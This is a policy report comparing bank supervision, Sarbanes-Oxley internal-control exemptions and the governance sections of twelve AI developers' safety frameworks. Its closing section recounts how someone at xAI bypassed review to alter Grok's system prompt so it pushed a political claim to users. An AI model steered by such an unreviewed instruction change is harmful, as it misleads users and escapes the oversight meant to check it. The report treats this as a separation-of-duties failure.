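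The OCC would keep its existing power to designate a smaller bank if it finds that the bank's operations are highly complex or otherwise present a heightened risk. This power could cover a bank that is dangerous but not enormous, but the OCC has said since 2014 that it expects to use it only "in extraordinary circumstances", when a bank's operations are highly complex relative to its ability to manage risk. A national bank that resembled SVB might well escape designation, because it would be far below the $700 billion threshold and because taking deposits and buying government-backed bonds is not complex. To designate it, the OCC would have to rely on the broader wording about heightened risk, and would have to recognise that risk while devoting fewer examiners to banks of that size.

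The proposal does not appear to be final. Comments closed on 2 March 2026, and the OCC's (2026) list of final rules for 2026, whose latest entry is dated 1 September, does not include it. The $50 billion threshold therefore still applied at that date. Even if the OCC adopts the change, the holding companies of many excluded banks would remain subject to the Federal Reserve's standards. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that a bank that replaces its present system with an automated one may struggle to reverse the change if a later administration wants to return to the old approach.

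### Tying supervisory criticism to financial harm

On 27 August 2026, the OCC and FDIC issued a rule that limits when supervisors can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must correct. Many of the open findings at SVB were of this kind. The rule affects banks of every size that the two agencies supervise and takes effect on 2 November 2026.

Under the new test, as described in a law firm's client alert on Mondaq (2026), examiners may issue a formal finding if a practice departs from prudent standards and has caused material financial harm, or could reasonably be expected to do so under current or foreseeable conditions. They may also issue one for an actual breach of banking law, without showing material harm. To take enforcement action over an unsafe practice, such as ordering the bank to stop it, they generally need to show that material harm has occurred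 or is likely. Concerns that don't justify a formal finding are supervisory observations. The bank doesn't have to write an action plan in response to an observation or tell its board, and examiners may not escalate one merely because the bank ignored it.

The definition of harm is narrow. It covers capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, which are all the components of the standard US bank rating except the quality of management (Mondaq, *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*, 2026). Examiners can still make a formal finding about poor management, but they have to connect it to financial harm. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, concludes that banks now bear more of the responsibility for managing risk.

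The test is also proportionate, because a loss that is material for a community bank may be trivial for a large one. In this respect the rule is closer to the European approach than to an asset threshold. Examiners also keep some influence, because they can still consider observations when they rate a bank's management and must label repeat findings as repeats, which encourages escalation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance, which later leaders could withdraw more easily than a rule.

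Under this rule, an examiner could still have issued a formal finding about SVB's exposure to interest rates, because liquidity and market risk both count. But in 2021, when rates were close to zero, the examiner would have had to argue that a steep rise was foreseeable. The vacancy for a chief risk officer would probably have produced only an observation unless the examiner could link it to likely losses. A bank can fix a vacancy or a weak committee fairly cheaply before it loses money, but evidence of material harm may come when little time remains to act.

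The test would suit a frontier developer even less. A developer could release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals without suffering a large loss itself. A supervisor who wanted to limit criticism to material harm would have to count harm to outsiders, which company accounts do not measure.

### Whether risk committees and risk officers reduce risk

Regulators require banks to have risk committees and risk officers on the assumption that these make banks safer. Ellul and Yerramilli found evidence that strong risk functions do make banks safer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues examined a different question, whether the Dodd-Frank requirements made banks safer, and found no evidence that they did.

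In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk function. The index reflects factors such as the chief risk officer's seniority and relative pay, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is.

During the financial crisis, US bank holding companies that had scored higher on the index beforehand had fewer bad loans, performed better and had lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

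Caution might explain the result, since cautious banks may both hire strong risk officers and make safer loans. In the 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out using hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed bank holding companies from 2000 to 2008. They controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also used bank fixed effects, which compare each bank with itself over time, so that a bank's permanent caution cannot produce the result. The relationship held, including when they allowed for the possibility that past risk influences a bank's controls. These methods cannot fully exclude a change that affects both a bank's controls and its risk, such as a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and also sells the riskiest loans.

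Balasubramanyan and colleagues had a better way to test whether risk committees and risk officers reduce risk or whether cautious banks are just more likely to have them, because Dodd-Frank forced some banks to create a committee or appoint an officer whether or not they were cautious. Other banks already had them. Fifth Third Bancorp, a Cincinnati bank with $117 billion in assets in 2012, had given its risk and compliance committee that name in 2003, seven years before the law.

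Their first method, difference-in-differences, compared the change in risk at banks that had to adopt the new functions with the change at banks that did not. Suppose a measure of risk fell from 30 to 24 at banks that had to create a committee, and from 28 to 22 at banks that already had one. Risk fell by 6 in both groups, so the new committees cannot explain the fall.

Their second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above a threshold with banks just below it. A company with $10.5 billion in assets is much like one with $9.5 billion, except that the law required only the larger one to have a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop abruptly at the threshold. The authors wanted to run the same test for chief risk officers on companies with between $20 billion and $80 billion in assets, but there were too few, so that result comes from the first method alone.

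They found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), did find strong evidence that risk fell after Dodd-Frank became law, but the fall was not due to the committees or officers. The law contained many other measures, and banks may also have become more careful after the crisis. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a summary from Drexel LeBow, the business school where Naveen Daniel works, also reports a greater focus on risk that was unrelated to the two requirements.

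The answer also depends on how one measures risk. A summary of the research by Case Western Reserve University reports little or no reduction in risk on standard measures such as the volatility of a bank's shares. A less common measure, the estimated probability that a bank will default, was more sensitive to changes in the risks banks took. Ellul and Yerramilli focused on losses in the worst conditions, which are closer to what regulators worry about. A risk officer who prevents one disastrous bet in ten years may have little effect on volatility in the other nine.

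The studies also cover different banks and years. Ellul and Yerramilli looked mainly at the largest banks over a period that included the crisis, when weak controls were most likely to show up as losses. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested the committee rule on banks near $10 billion in assets, and after 2010 new capital rules and closer supervision affected many banks at once. A committee may add less in a calm period or at a smaller bank, where the directors already know the main borrowers.

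The most important difference between the studies is probably what they measured. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much authority a risk function had, whereas Dodd-Frank mainly required banks to have one. A bank that appoints a committee only because the law requires it can choose agreeable directors and give them little information. Drexel LeBow concludes that some oversight functions may work better when a firm adapts them to its needs than when a general law imposes them. That is possible, but the study tested a requirement to have the functions and did not compare it with a tailored alternative. The study does give lawmakers a reason to specify the committee's powers and the risk officer's access to it, as the OCC did in 2014. SVB had a board risk committee throughout 2022, so a study that recorded only whether a committee existed would have counted the bank as compliant.

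## Small public companies: separation of duties and audits of internal control

A control over a company's accounts may exist on paper but fail in practice, as SVB's risk committee did. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other corporations. Section 404 of the act requires the managers of a US public company to report each year on whether its financial controls work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must check that report. Small companies that are exempt from the auditor's check must still have controls and report on them. Researchers have measured some of the costs and benefits of this exemption.

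### The managers' assessment and the auditor's opinion

Internal control over financial reporting means the procedures that keep a company's published accounts reliable, such as approving payments and reconciling bank statements. Section 404(a) requires managers to accept responsibility for these controls in the annual report and to assess whether they were effective at the end of the financial year. Managers cannot call the controls effective if they know of a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. If they fix the flaw before the end of the year, the assessment might not mention it.

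Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits a company's accounts to give its own opinion on the company's internal controls. The firm checks whether the figures are right, as in an ordinary audit, and also tests whether the company's procedures would catch a wrong figure.

Exempt companies still have their accounts audited. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, the auditor of an exempt company must find out how the relevant controls are designed and whether the company has put them in place. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, it must tell the managers and the board's audit committee in writing. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) adds that the auditor may test whether the controls work but does not have to give an opinion on them.

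### Who is exempt

The SEC measures a company's size mainly by its public float, the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold. A company worth $1 billion has a float of only $50 million if its founder owns 95% of the shares. Float is a sensible measure of how much outside investors could lose, but it also favours companies with a dominant founder, the person best placed to override controls.

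A company is currently exempt from the auditor's opinion if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its float is below $75 million
- its float is below $700 million and its annual revenue is below $100 million
- it went public within about the past five years, has annual revenue below $1.235 billion, has not issued more than $1 billion in ordinary debt over three years, and is not yet a "large accelerated filer", a status that generally starts at $700 million in float

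Between 2003 and 2009, the SEC repeatedly postponed section 404 for companies with a public float below $75 million. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them from needing the auditor's opinion. Congress extended the exemption to newly public companies in 2012, and the SEC extended it to companies with low revenue in 2020, on the grounds that much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size.

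In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger change. It would require the auditor's opinion only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion that have reported publicly for at least 60 months. This would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now need the opinion. The rules were still proposals on 23 November 2026, and in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expected final versions in early 2027.

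The SEC argues that investors would keep most of their protection, because the companies above the new limits account for 93.5% of total public float. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that about 81% of companies would fall below them. He also notes in his comment letter (Georgiev, 2026) that Congress designed the relief for newly public companies to be temporary, whereas the SEC would make lighter treatment permanent for any company that stays below the limits. The SEC's percentage is a fair measure of how much money would remain covered, but investors in companies below the limits would have less protection.

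Some people on both sides have money at stake. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, relays a *Financial Times* report that accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. Cohn (2026), in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, reports that the IIA, which represents internal auditors, has urged the SEC to reject a separate New York Stock Exchange proposal to give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit function. If the SEC approved both proposals, a newly listed company could go five years with neither an internal audit team nor an outside opinion on its controls.

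### A finance office of three people

Section 404 does not specify how many people must handle a payment. In its 2007 guidance, the SEC told managers to start with the errors that could seriously distort the accounts, identify the controls that would prevent or catch them, and do the most testing where the risk is greatest. In a small company, managers can rely partly on what they see of the controls in their daily work. The PCAOB's auditing standard recognises that a company with few accounting staff may need alternatives to separation of duties, and it requires the auditor to judge whether those alternatives work. In 2011 SEC staff found that compliance costs had fallen significantly since the regulators issued the standard and the guidance.

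Suppose a listed manufacturer with a public float of $60 million has a clerk, an accountant and a finance director. The clerk enters suppliers' invoices, the finance director approves payment, and the accountant reconciles the bank statement with the company's ledger each month. These three tasks are separated, but each person also has other work that creates a gap. The company can fill the gaps with compensating controls of the kind COSO recommends.

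| Step | Gap in the separation | Compensating control |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk enters invoices | The clerk also adds new suppliers, so he could invent one and enter its invoices | Before each round of payments, the accountant reads a system report of new suppliers and changed bank details, and phones each supplier |
| The finance director approves payments | The director also orders services, so she could approve an inflated bill from a friend | The chief executive inspects the contract and invoice for everything the director orders |
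| The accountant reconciles the bank statement | The accountant covers for the clerk during holidays, so he sometimes checks his own entries | The finance director reads the supplier report in those weeks, and the chief executive checks that month's reconciliation against a statement that comes straight from the bank |

If the clerk invents a cleaning company and enters a $4,000 invoice with his own bank details, the finance director may well approve it, because the office does need cleaning. The reconciliation won't reveal the fraud, since the bank statement and the ledger both show a payment of $4,000. The phone call can reveal it if the accountant looks up the number himself instead of taking it from the invoice.

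These controls also depend on reports that nobody in the office can alter. If the finance director has administrator rights to the accounting system, she could add a supplier and remove it from the report. The company should therefore give those rights to someone outside the office. Even then, two of the three could collude, or the chief executive could order all three to ignore wrongdoing.

The most likely failure is that a busy accountant ticks off the supplier report without phoning anyone. The finance director, who prepares the managers' assessment, sees a ticked report before every round of payments and concludes that the control works. An auditor who had to give an opinion on the controls might pick several weeks and ask for evidence of the calls. But the company, with a float of $60 million, is exempt from that requirement, so its auditor could stop after confirming that the procedure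 exists.

### What the exemption saves

The cost of the auditor's opinion is hard to isolate, because companies disclose their total audit fees but not how much they spend on section 404(b). In 2019 the SEC estimated the total cost at $210,000 per company per year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, examined 98 companies that had lost the exemption. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year they lost it, though probably only part of the rise was due to section 404(b). Fees generally levelled off the following year.

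If each of the 1,596 companies saved $219,000, the total would be about $350 million a year. That is broadly consistent with the $400 million that the accounting firms reportedly fear losing, since the companies in the SEC's proposal are larger than those in the GAO's sample.

A fixed fee takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* describes an earlier GAO report from 2006, in which companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. But the SEC had postponed section 404 for most of the smallest companies then, so the gap mainly reflects the cost of ordinary audits. It shows how large a burden an additional audit might be for small companies. For a frontier developer, a fee of $219,000 would be small compared with the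 cost of training a model, although an audit of safety claims might cost far more than an audit of financial controls.

The SEC's delays also allowed economists to study section 404 as a natural experiment, in which a rule applies to some companies but not to similar ones. US companies with a float below $75 million could put off section 404 altogether, while foreign companies below $700 million could put off only the auditor's opinion. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) used these limits to separate the effects of section 404 from other influences on companies at the time. He found that companies subject to it reported their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but that compliance was costly and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

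Iliev's result is weaker evidence against the auditor's opinion alone, because small US companies above the limit had to start both parts of section 404 together. It also reflects the expensive first years, before the 2007 guidance. Ivy Zhang also used the delays, in a study that the SEC summarises. Among companies with a median market value of $22 million, those given a longer postponement gained 1.3% in value relative to those given a shorter one. Among companies with a median value of $509 million, the difference was not significant. This supports an exemption for very small companies but gives little reason to extend one to companies worth $1 billion.

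In 2024, fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to obtain the auditor's opinion. Most managers therefore seem to think it costs the company more than it is worth, though they have little reason to count the benefits to outsiders, such as greater confidence in the market. Some managers may also prefer to avoid close scrutiny by an auditor. The size limits mainly address direct costs such as fees, but Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) argued in testimony to a House subcommittee that regulation also has important indirect costs, which may not depend on a firm's size.

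### What exempt companies leave undisclosed

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay compared what exempt companies saved in audit fees with the cost of the weaknesses those companies did not disclose or fix. They first measured how much more audit fees rose at companies that needed the auditor's opinion than at exempt ones. The data covered 2003 to 2014, according to freewritings.law (2018). The difference averaged $73,165 a year, and exempt companies saved a total of $388 million from 2007 to 2014. That total equals $73,165 multiplied by 5,302, the number of "exempt firms" that freewritings.law gives for the sample, so the 5,302 are probably annual observations that count many companies more than once.

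However, *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that companies lost $719 million in operating performance because they did not fix weaknesses in their internal controls. A company with unreliable stock records, for example, may buy parts it already has. The paper also estimates that failure to disclose weak controls delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

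The fairer comparison is between the $719 million cost and the $388 million in fee savings. Adding the delayed fall in share prices, for a total cost of $1.65 billion, would be a mistake because the prices would have fallen anyway, and the delay mostly shifted the loss from people who sold in the meantime to people who bought. The fairer comparison still counts against the exemption, but the fee savings leave out staff time, and badly run companies may have both weak controls and poor results without one causing the other.

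The 2020 exemption for companies with low revenue had a different result. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared companies below the new $100 million revenue limit with companies just above it, before and after the change. Few of the newly exempt companies kept the auditor's opinion, but the researchers found no evidence that material weaknesses, misstatements or unusual accounting adjustments increased among them.

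The result for material weaknesses is the least reassuring of these, because it relies on managers' own reports. If managers became worse at spotting weaknesses once auditors stopped testing for them, the number reported would not rise. The results for misstatements and accounting adjustments are stronger evidence, though a misstatement is also counted only if someone finds it. Companies with little revenue often have simple accounts, and controls that an auditor has recently tested may take years to weaken. The study therefore supports the 2020 exemption reasonably well, but gives less support for exempting companies with a float of $1.9 billion and complicated sales contracts.

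In SEC data from 2021 to 2024, managers reported ineffective controls in about 42% of annual assessments at the smallest class of filers, which do not need an auditor's opinion on those controls. The figure was 16% in the middle class, most of which do need the opinion, and 5% in the largest. These differences do not measure the effect of the exemption, because small companies also tend to be younger and have fewer accounting staff. About a quarter of the smallest filers reported ineffective controls four years in a row, so requiring companies to disclose a weakness evidently does not guarantee that they will fix it.

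The rate of serious accounting errors differs much less between the groups. Excluding newly public companies with special status, 5.4% of the smallest filers later corrected a material error in their accounts for a given year between 2021 and 2023, compared with 4.8% of the middle class of filers. Either many of the reported weaknesses do little harm or some of the errors remain undiscovered. In its 2025 report, the GAO examined corrections by 100 companies from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 had also cited ineffective controls, compared with 26 of the 44 others, but the sample was not representative.

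Some evidence suggests that investors value the auditor's opinion. In a study that the SEC cites, the cost of equity (the return that shareholders demand) fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points relative to the market for companies that had disclosed weak controls and later received a clean opinion. Part of that fall may reflect the repairs to the controls, but the auditor's opinion gave investors a reason to believe they had worked.

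### Staying below the limit

A company can keep the exemption by holding down its float. If its float is $74 million and it needs $10 million for a new factory, it can borrow the money instead of selling shares. Economists look for this behaviour by counting the companies just above and just below a limit. An unusually large number just below it, known as bunching, suggests that some stayed there deliberately.

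Dhammika Dharmapala found such bunching below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 but almost none from 2010 to 2015. The 2007 guidance may have helped by making compliance cheaper. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu studied 1992 to 2018 and found bunching around three float limits, which companies achieved mainly by replacing equity with debt. The exemption can therefore save a company an audit fee but leave it with more debt, and so more vulnerable if its business declines. Ewens, Xiao and Xu also found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of US public companies, a decline the SEC hopes its proposal will help reverse.

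The SEC acknowledges that companies might bunch below $2 billion if it adopts the new limit, and that its count of newly exempt companies would then be too low. Under the proposal, a company would need the auditor's opinion only after exceeding the limit two years in a row, and the SEC would average its share price over ten trading days instead of using a single day. These changes would keep a company from losing the exemption because of a brief jump in its share price. They would also give a company a year to bring its float back down after it first exceeds the limit.

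## Twelve AI developers' own safety frameworks

Frontier developers began by writing their own standards, whereas even a small public company that is exempt from the auditor's opinion must assess its controls against a legal standard. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The twelve range from Amazon and Microsoft to Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Capable developers missing from the list include Mistral AI, which made the promise but had not published a framework, and DeepSeek, which had done neither.

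METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks. Nine contain conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development, but only six contain both. In these totals, a passing mention counts the same as a detailed procedure.

### How the study graded the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies on how much they promise and how firmly. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a decent one with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may".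 One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

The governance criteria fall into six groups, and most of them would be familiar to a bank supervisor.

| Area | What the graders looked for | Some of the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Risk owners, a management risk committee, a go/no-go protocol, emergency procedures | G42, 90% for its committee; Microsoft, 75% for risk owners |
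| Advice and challenge | An executive risk officer, an advisory committee, a central risk team, people who can challenge managers | OpenAI, 90% for its advisory committee; Anthropic, 75% for its risk officer |
| Audit | Internal and external audit | Microsoft, 50% for internal audit; G42, 90% for external audit |
| Board oversight | A board risk committee, or another body that oversees managers | OpenAI and Naver, 90% for a board committee; Anthropic, 75% for its Trust |
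| Culture | Leaders' commitments, risk awareness in daily work, safe ways to report concerns | Anthropic and G42, 90% for reporting concerns |
| Transparency | Publication of risks and governance structures, sharing of information with governments and other developers | Microsoft, 90% for describing its structure |

The graders were not fully independent. They worked at SaferAI, a research organisation, and took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance. The authors disclose these ties and publish a quotation and a reason for each score, so readers can check for favouritism.

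### Who decides and who objects

The median score for governance was 20%. Anthropic came first with 49%, followed by G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, came last with 7%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from its competitors would score 75%.

The companies did best on go/no-go protocols. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, so most had written down how they decide whether to release a model, but far fewer had written down who may challenge the decision. The frameworks mostly describe the first line of the three lines model. Eight companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. No company clearly described a central team that coordinates all its work on AI risk.

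Even the better provisions have gaps. Microsoft got its 50% for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit, but Microsoft does not specify whether the auditors assess the risks of its models or only check that staff followed the procedure. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only procedure. None of the twelve developers promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

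Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance exists mainly because developers have not adopted practices that are already available. Banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of AI models, so even a company that copied its competitors' best provisions for analysing risk would score only 39%. The explanation is plausible, but adopting the practices may not be enough. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no evidence that banks became safer when the law made them create risk committees. A developer could likewise raise its score without becoming safer if it appointed a committee with little power.

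### What a grade can show about practice

A grade shows what a company has publicly promised, and repeated grading shows when the promise changes. In its February 2025 framework, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement. Stelling and colleagues found that the August version changed these promises to things xAI "may" do. Google DeepMind also changed its framework, and neither company explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

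A developer's practice can be better or worse than its framework suggests. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions. Its third, from September 2025, refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and the company lost marks for the change, although the councils may still be meeting. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's capabilities and tests.

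The auditor of an exempt small company at least confirms that a control exists, but the graders had to take the developer's word for it. They also scored whether a process existed, not how good it was. A company could promise an outside audit, hire a lenient or inexpert auditor, and still get a high mark. Other graders use different evidence and reach different results. AI Lab Watch, which also counts published research and model documentation, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, compared with overall scores of 21% and 20% here.

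The best evidence of how a developer applies its framework sometimes comes from the developer itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its own policy in a few ways during the first year. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic considered the risk minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, reasoning that rushing makes the tests worse. That may well be right, but Anthropic was able to change the deadline itself, which a bank cannot do when its supervisor sets the deadline.

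### Whether larger companies score higher

In banking, larger firms must have more elaborate checks. If AI developers followed the same pattern voluntarily, the companies with the most revenue would have the highest governance scores. Stelling and colleagues did not test this. The grouping below is this report's own and combines their scores with rough levels of revenue. Five of the developers are, or belong to, listed corporations that each reported more than $100 billion in annual revenue before the study. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts annual revenue at the end of 2025 at $24 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic, the two best-known independent developers.

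| Revenue | Governance scores | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Above $100 billion | Microsoft 25%, NVIDIA 23%, Amazon 21%, Meta 15%, Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet) 12% | 21% |
| $9 billion to $24 billion | Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35% | 42% |
| Smaller, or no comparable figure | G42 38%, Naver 18%, xAI 16%, Magic 10%, Cohere 7% | 16% |

Larger companies do not consistently score higher. The five companies with more than $100 billion in revenue all score between 12% and 25%, while the other seven range from 7% to 49%. A rule that applied only to those five would have missed the three highest scorers. Twelve companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and Alphabet's revenue is a poor guide to how many people at Google DeepMind work on safety.

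The big technology companies' scores may also understate their internal governance. Most such companies had internal audit teams when Schuett wrote, so a zero for Amazon or Meta probably means that the company has auditors but its framework gives them no role. That is still a weakness, because auditors may never look at a model's release if it isn't part of their job.

Revenue can also change too quickly to be a good basis for a rule. According to ETV Bharat, which relays a *Financial Times* report, Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. The EU's test for small banks averages assets over four years. A similar average of revenue would have greatly understated Anthropic's size in May 2026.

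### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and the promises several developers made in the White House Accord that September. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that before the rewrite, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors with a model that could largely automate AI research. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

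The old promise was less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic revised the policy four times between the February rewrite and July.

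Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version) centres on a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. The board and the Trust normally receive the report after that decision and can object, but the policy does not require the company to wait for their consent.

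The one important exception is when a major reason for proceeding with a risky model is that competitors' models already pose much the same danger. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. This extra check is well placed, because almost any developer could use that argument to excuse almost any release. But the check only works if someone recognises that the argument played a major role, and the chief executive and the officer are presumably the first to judge that.

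The Responsible Scaling Officer is the company's closest equivalent to a bank's chief risk officer, but the officer both approves development and deployment decisions and oversees whether the company follows the policy. Campos and colleagues would separate these roles so that nobody monitors their own decisions. The policy does not specify whom the officer answers to. Employees who suspect a breach can report it anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not work for the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets a summary of the complaints every quarter.

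Anthropic must seek outside review when a report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see almost everything, and may publish criticism as long as they keep confidential details secret. In the framework versions the study graded, no developer offered reviewers this freedom to publish.

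The requirement applies only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automating research. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic itself revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July, whereas a bank cannot change the €5 billion limit that determines whether it counts as small.

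Anthropic has also limited which employees can read its full risk reports, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Until July, all employees with ordinary clearance could read them. Now at least 200 see the full reports, and the rest see a version with minimal omissions. Two hundred is still a large number of readers, but as the company expands, they will be a shrinking share of the people who might notice a mistake.

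### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly than Anthropic does. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

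Like a bank's risk committee, the committee leaves the final say to the full board. The advisory group is weaker than it appears, because the leadership can also decide without it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. If "may" means that some models go ahead without either body, the board can reverse those decisions only if someone tells it about them.

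In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team that tested models for catastrophic risks and moved its senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told ETV Bharat that its leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. If so, they still have a reporting line to senior leadership that does not run through product management, which matters most for their independence.

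In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in it. The safety publications that OpenAI listed between 7 October and 9 November do not include a new version, so the April 2025 version still appears to apply. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California and EU law.

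Google DeepMind and Microsoft disclose less about who can stop a release. Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils from its framework, so an outsider cannot tell from it who recommends, who decides or whether they are the same people. The framework also lets the company justify a release by comparing the model's risks with those of competitors' models. Anthropic needs its board's approval to rely on that argument, but Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to the unnamed governance function.

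Microsoft authorizes designated senior executives to manage risk and reviews its framework every six months. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though Stelling and colleagues found the role's duties unclear. As an established corporation, it can use existing checks, such as its internal auditors and protected channels for staff concerns.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can block or reverse a release |
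|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft the risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, when the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named |
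| Microsoft | Not clearly described | Designated senior executives | No board committee with a clear role |

Only the first two developers give outsiders enough detail to ask whether a particular release followed the rules. Even at those two, executives with a commercial interest in the answer decide first.

### The change to Grok's instructions

These bodies deal with large decisions, such as whether to release a model. A single employee can also cause harm by changing a model that is already in use. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said in a post on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before it reads a user's question. In the early hours of 14 May, the prompt was changed to instruct Grok to give a particular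 answer on a political subject. xAI said the change broke its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process.

This was a failure of separation of duties. xAI required a second person to review changes before they reached users, but someone wrote a change and put it into effect without that review. The rule may have relied on employees choosing to follow it, or someone may have had enough access to bypass it. The finance director in the earlier example could similarly use administrator rights to avoid review by adding a supplier and deleting it from the report. Requiring a second person's approval is an effective control only if the system blocks changes that lack it.

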